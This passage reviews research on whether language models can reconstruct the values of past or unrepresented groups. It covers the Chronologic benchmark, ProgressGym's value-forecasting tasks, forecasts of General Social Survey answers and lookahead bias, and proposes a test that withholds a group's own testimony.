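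Suh and colleagues also report that the improvement extended to groups missing from the training data. However, members of a missing group usually belong to other groups that were in the data, since everyone has an age, a sex and an income. A model trained on the answers of poor people, women and Southerners would have some basis for predicting how a poor Southern woman would answer. It would have much less basis for predicting the answers of people whom pollsters had not reached as members of any group.

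### Speaking from a position in the past

Nobody can survey the people of 1850, so Underwood and colleagues took their correct answers from texts of the period. *Chronologic* consists of 866 questions drawn from 187 English texts of 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a position from which to answer, sometimes quite precisely. For example, a model has to say how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves and founded the Hindu College well before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from a British government commission of 1882, which gave Macaulay the credit.

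For the hardest questions, a modern model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each new answer with real period passages and with wrong answers of varying quality. Underwood and colleagues set the scale so that the average real passage would score 90. The models' scores for writing in a specified voice were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 |
| talkie, trained for conversation | 32.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 |
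| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4, told the wrong context | 54.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 |

GPT-5.4's score dropped almost 14 points when it received the wrong context, which is good evidence that models use the description of the speaker and don't just write generic old-fashioned prose. Models have also improved a lot since GPT-4o. But the scores depend on a difficult judgement. When pairs of human readers compared two answers, they agreed with each other only two-thirds of the time, and with the automatic ranking about as often.

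The best models' training data could also have included some of the books. Underwood and colleagues avoided famous authors and asked four models to fill in obscure names from 16 of the books. The models failed on all 240 attempts, which suggests that they had not memorised the texts. But the test did not include GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

Even the best models tend to caricature. Underwood and colleagues noticed characters who say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women who are exaggeratedly pious. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with living groups. In both cases, the models exaggerate whatever distinguishes the group from the modern reader. A value learner that relied on such answers might overestimate how much Victorian women cared about religion and underestimate how much they cared about money or sleep.

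The reasoning models could often detect these faults. When Underwood and colleagues showed each model one of its own poor answers beside the real passage, the models chose the real one 71% to 84% of the time. A learner might therefore improve its account of a group by drafting several versions and criticising them. But a learner trying to recover lost views would have only its own drafts to compare, with no real passage among them.

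Most of the right answers come from people who could publish. Underwood and colleagues added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books printed in Bombay, Dublin, Madras, Peking and Tokyo. They still call the collection disproportionately elite, and say that a model of people picked at random off the street in 1850 would need a different test, which would be very hard to build.

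### Following and predicting values in ProgressGym

The other source of right answers is what people later came to believe. A model that could predict nineteenth-century moral views from eighteenth-century writing might also be able to correct for the prejudices in its own training text. Qiu and colleagues built *ProgressGym* partly to study this. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will reinforce today's moral mistakes, as a system trained in 1800 might have reinforced slavery.

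They trained 18 models, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They asked each model thousands of questions and condensed its answers into 19 numbers that describe its values. Some numbers measure how strongly the answers support a rule such as not deceiving people, or how much weight they give to loyalty or authority. Others measure whether the answers reflect a traditional or modern view of the world. They compared two models' values by taking the cosine between their lists of numbers, as researchers do with word vectors. The cosine is 1 when the numbers in both lists are in exactly the same proportions.

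The century models stand in for people in three tasks. In the first task, called following, an AI system sees which answers each century's model prefers, trains on those preferences and earns points for matching that century's values. In the prediction task, it sees the same preferences but earns points for being close to the values of later centuries. In the third task, the AI system and the simulated people influence each other. The simulated people train on the AI system's output as well as on the next century's, and the score measures how close they come to the values that later centuries actually held. A system that kept repeating old values to them would slow their movement toward those later values.

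Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of learner. The first kind simply trains on the current preferences. The second extends the trend and trains on the preferences it expects to come next. In the simplest case, a straight line, the rule is

next = 2 × current − previous

They code a preference as +1 for one answer or −1 for the other. If it was −1 in the seventeenth century and +1 in the eighteenth, the line gives +3 for the nineteenth, and the learner counts that preference three times in training. The best scores were:

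| Task | Full score | Following current values | Extending the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Prediction | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Mutual influence | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Learners that tried to predict the future therefore predicted it no better than learners that kept up with the present. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and ran the experiments only on the smaller, 8-billion-parameter models.

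The scores may also look better than they are. Because none of the 19 numbers is negative, even different values can have a high cosine. In an invented example with two numbers, one model scores 0.6 on loyalty and 0.4 on fairness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6. Their priorities are opposite, but the cosine is still 0.92. The best result on the following task works out to an average of 0.88 per century. The published comparison includes only the two kinds of learner, so it doesn't show what a model that ignored the preferences would score.

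### Models that had already read the future

A more basic problem is that Qiu and colleagues made these models by further training Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024 after training it on more than 15 trillion tokens of mostly modern text. The historical collection is 38 gigabytes, or very roughly 10 billion tokens, and each model was trained on only one century's share of it. The "thirteenth-century" model had therefore been trained on text about abolition, votes for women and the United Nations before its training on the medieval texts began.

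Modern models also prepared the material. Mistral-7B cleaned the historical texts and was instructed to translate old English and other languages into modern English. GPT-4 selected about 3,000 examples to teach the century models to hold a conversation, choosing ones it classified as neutral in their values and free of references to any period. One published answer suggests how much of the modern starting point remained. When a user asked about God and the king, the larger thirteenth-century model replied that "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". The reply compares monarchies from the outside, as a modern encyclopedia would, which a subject of Henry III would have had no reason to do.

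Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their century models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. The AI systems in the tasks start from the same kind of model, so they too have read about the values they are supposed to predict. A high score on the prediction task could therefore come from memory instead of foresight, a problem economists call lookahead bias. Comparing the two kinds of learner is more useful because both begin with the same knowledge, but it still cannot show that either would work on a future nobody has written about.

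Telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not solve this. Yakura and colleagues cite evidence that a model told to adopt an earlier cutoff date may still use later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. A model told that the year is 1900 might avoid mentioning that women later won the vote, but still rate the suffragists' arguments above their opponents' because it was trained on text written after the suffragists won.

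Period models avoid most of this problem. Luo and colleagues measured how well models predicted descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. Period models did worse on events after their cutoff, while Llama 3.1, a close relative of the model behind *ProgressGym*, did about equally well throughout. But talkie, a period model whose text was supposed to end in 1930, could still name the American president of 1936.

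Modern models also helped to tune the period models. Claude Sonnet helped train talkie, and Claude Opus wrote the instructions that went with the 1913 model's smaller set of examples. People then checked those instructions for anachronisms. If a modern model's questions about old texts tend to concern fairness, the period model may learn to treat fairness as more important than the texts' authors did. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing the period model before it has learned to converse, but it is then much harder to question.

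Researchers could use period models to test foresight. Luo and colleagues mention Ranke-4B, a family of models with training-data cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could have the 1913 version predict attitudes in the 1930s, then compare its predictions with early opinion polls. Polls would be a better check than later books because they include people who did not publish. The model's predictions would need to be more accurate than simply assuming that attitudes stayed the same, which is difficult over a short period.

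### Forecasting survey answers

In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) applies the same idea to recent surveys, using answers from the General Social Survey. He proposes treating alignment partly as a forecasting problem. Developers could predict how people's values will change and take the prediction into account, instead of fixing an AI system to today's values.

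In one test, Ghenis gave an OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, survey results up to 2010 and had it predict 16 results for 2024, such as support for legal abortion and for gun permits. Its predictions were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 points for assuming that nothing had changed since 2010. Ghenis reports that the model got the direction of change right in 15 cases, but two are marked wrong in his table.

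The model's training data ran to September 2021, so it could have included text about most of those 14 years. Ghenis acknowledges this and ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training data ended before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who said same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a range of 66% to 72%. The actual figure was 55%, so the prediction was off by 14 points, twice the error of assuming no change since 2021.

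Part of the dip may come from how the survey was run. Interviewers visited people at home until 2020, but by 2024 most people answered online, where they may be more candid. Ghenis also points to the political climate of an election year. He argues that the rise over nearly fifty years matters more than a three-year dip, but concedes that nobody knows yet whether the dip will last.

He may be right about the long trend. But if forecasters treat movements against the trend as noise and movements with it as evidence, no result can count against the forecast. For a fair test, they would have to specify in advance how long a reversal must last before they abandon the forecast.

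### Why later need not mean better

Even an accurate forecast of later values would not show that they are better. In 1870 the United States Constitution had just guaranteed Black men the vote, but by 1910 most Southern states had taken it away from nearly all the Black men who lived there. A model in 1870 that extended the trend would have missed this reversal. One that correctly predicted the opinions of white Southerners in 1910 would have predicted wide support for segregation, and an AI system that adopted those opinions as its own values would have become worse.

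*ProgressGym* assumes that values improve over time, because its prediction task counts closeness to later centuries as progress. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral change. This means they did not choose the values themselves, but rewarding whatever came next is still a moral choice. They also note that moral progress often depends on new concepts, which are much harder to extrapolate than a rising or falling number.

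Ghenis separates prediction from prescription, and says forecasts should inform democratic decisions instead of replacing them. He prefers to target the values people would hold with more wealth, better information and time to reflect. He suggests looking for clues to these values among people who are already well off. In the 2024 survey, 67% of the richest quarter accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter. He acknowledges that this does not show wealth causes the difference.

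This method could bring back the skew that a value learner is supposed to correct. If developers use the opinions of the rich to estimate what everyone would think after reflection, they give extra weight to the kind of people who wrote most of the text. The poor might change their minds if they had more money, but they might also know things about poverty that the rich would learn only by becoming poor, and that knowledge should count as better information too.

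### Holding back a group's testimony

A cleaner test would withhold a group's own words from the model. Researchers would choose a group and a date, collect text from before that date, remove whatever members of the group had written or said, and train a model from scratch on the rest. They would then have the model estimate what the members wanted and score its answers against the removed testimony.

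Researchers could avoid retraining by finding testimony published after an existing model's cutoff. One example is *Maternity: Letters from Working Women*, a collection of 160 letters about pregnancy and childbirth published in 1915 by the Women's Co-operative Guild, an English organisation of mostly working-class wives. The 1913 model was trained on many books by doctors, clymen and reformers, but its training data ends before this book appeared. Researchers could ask it what these women had most needed after giving birth, and what they thought had made them ill. They would also have to remove earlier statements by similar women, such as evidence given to official inquiries, because the model might repeat those.

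The prediction penalty provides a natural score, and researchers could express it as

share recovered = (penalty of printed opinion − penalty of model) / (penalty of printed opinion − lowest possible penalty)

"Printed opinion" means the answer the available books suggest. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of the letters express some wish, but only 30% of the books' remarks on the subject attribute it to such women. Printed opinion is then 30%, and giving that answer brings an average penalty of 1.49 bits per letter. The lowest possible penalty, from answering 80%, is 0.72 bits. A model that answers 60% has a penalty of 0.85 bits, so it recovers 83% of the difference.

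Even a model that knew nothing and answered 50% every time would recover 64%, so researchers would need to compare the model with that rule and other simple ones. Another rule is to assume that the women wanted whatever the books' authors wanted for themselves. If the model did no better than this second rule, reading about the women's circumstances would not have improved its answers beyond what it could get by assuming that people are much alike.

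The questions should also include some on which the women agreed with the books. Otherwise a model could score well by contradicting every printed opinion. Researchers should write the questions before seeing the model's answers, so that they cannot favour the subjects it gets right.

They could then put the group's testimony back a little at a time, retraining the model at each stage. If ten letters improved its answers about other women as much as a thousand more books by doctors did, developers would have a good reason to spend money on archives rather than larger general collections. If the letters made little difference, the model was either already inferring most of what they contained or unable to use them.

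The answer key would have its own biases. The Guild was campaigning for better care for mothers and chose which letters to print, and its members were better organised than most working-class women. The interviews with formerly enslaved people have different faults. They took place after talkie's cutoff, but the interviewees were recalling events from seventy years earlier, often to white interviewers, and talkie's text could already include published narratives such as Frederick Douglass's. Using several groups whose testimony has different biases would make the results more convincing. No version of the test can include people who left no testimony, and their views may be harder to infer for the same reasons they left none.

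Period models have not been trained on the testimony, but they are also less capable. One of them, talkie, scored only 32.9 in *Chronologic* on writing in a specified voice. The models that scored above 70 are much better at reasoning about a speaker's circumstances, but they may already have been trained on the letters or historians' accounts of them. Researchers could test these more capable models on papers that nobody has yet published or digitised, such as a box of servants' letters in a county record office. The models could not have memorised those letters, though historians' general conclusions about servants would still help them.

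None of the studies described here has run this test. *Chronologic* comes closest, because it has models speak from specified positions and scores them against real texts, some by authors from under-represented groups. But it does not remove a group's writing from the training data, and its questions cover logic, general knowledge and style as well as opinions. It also reports its main results by type of task rather than author, so they do not show whether models imitate the formerly enslaved man less accurately than the government officials.
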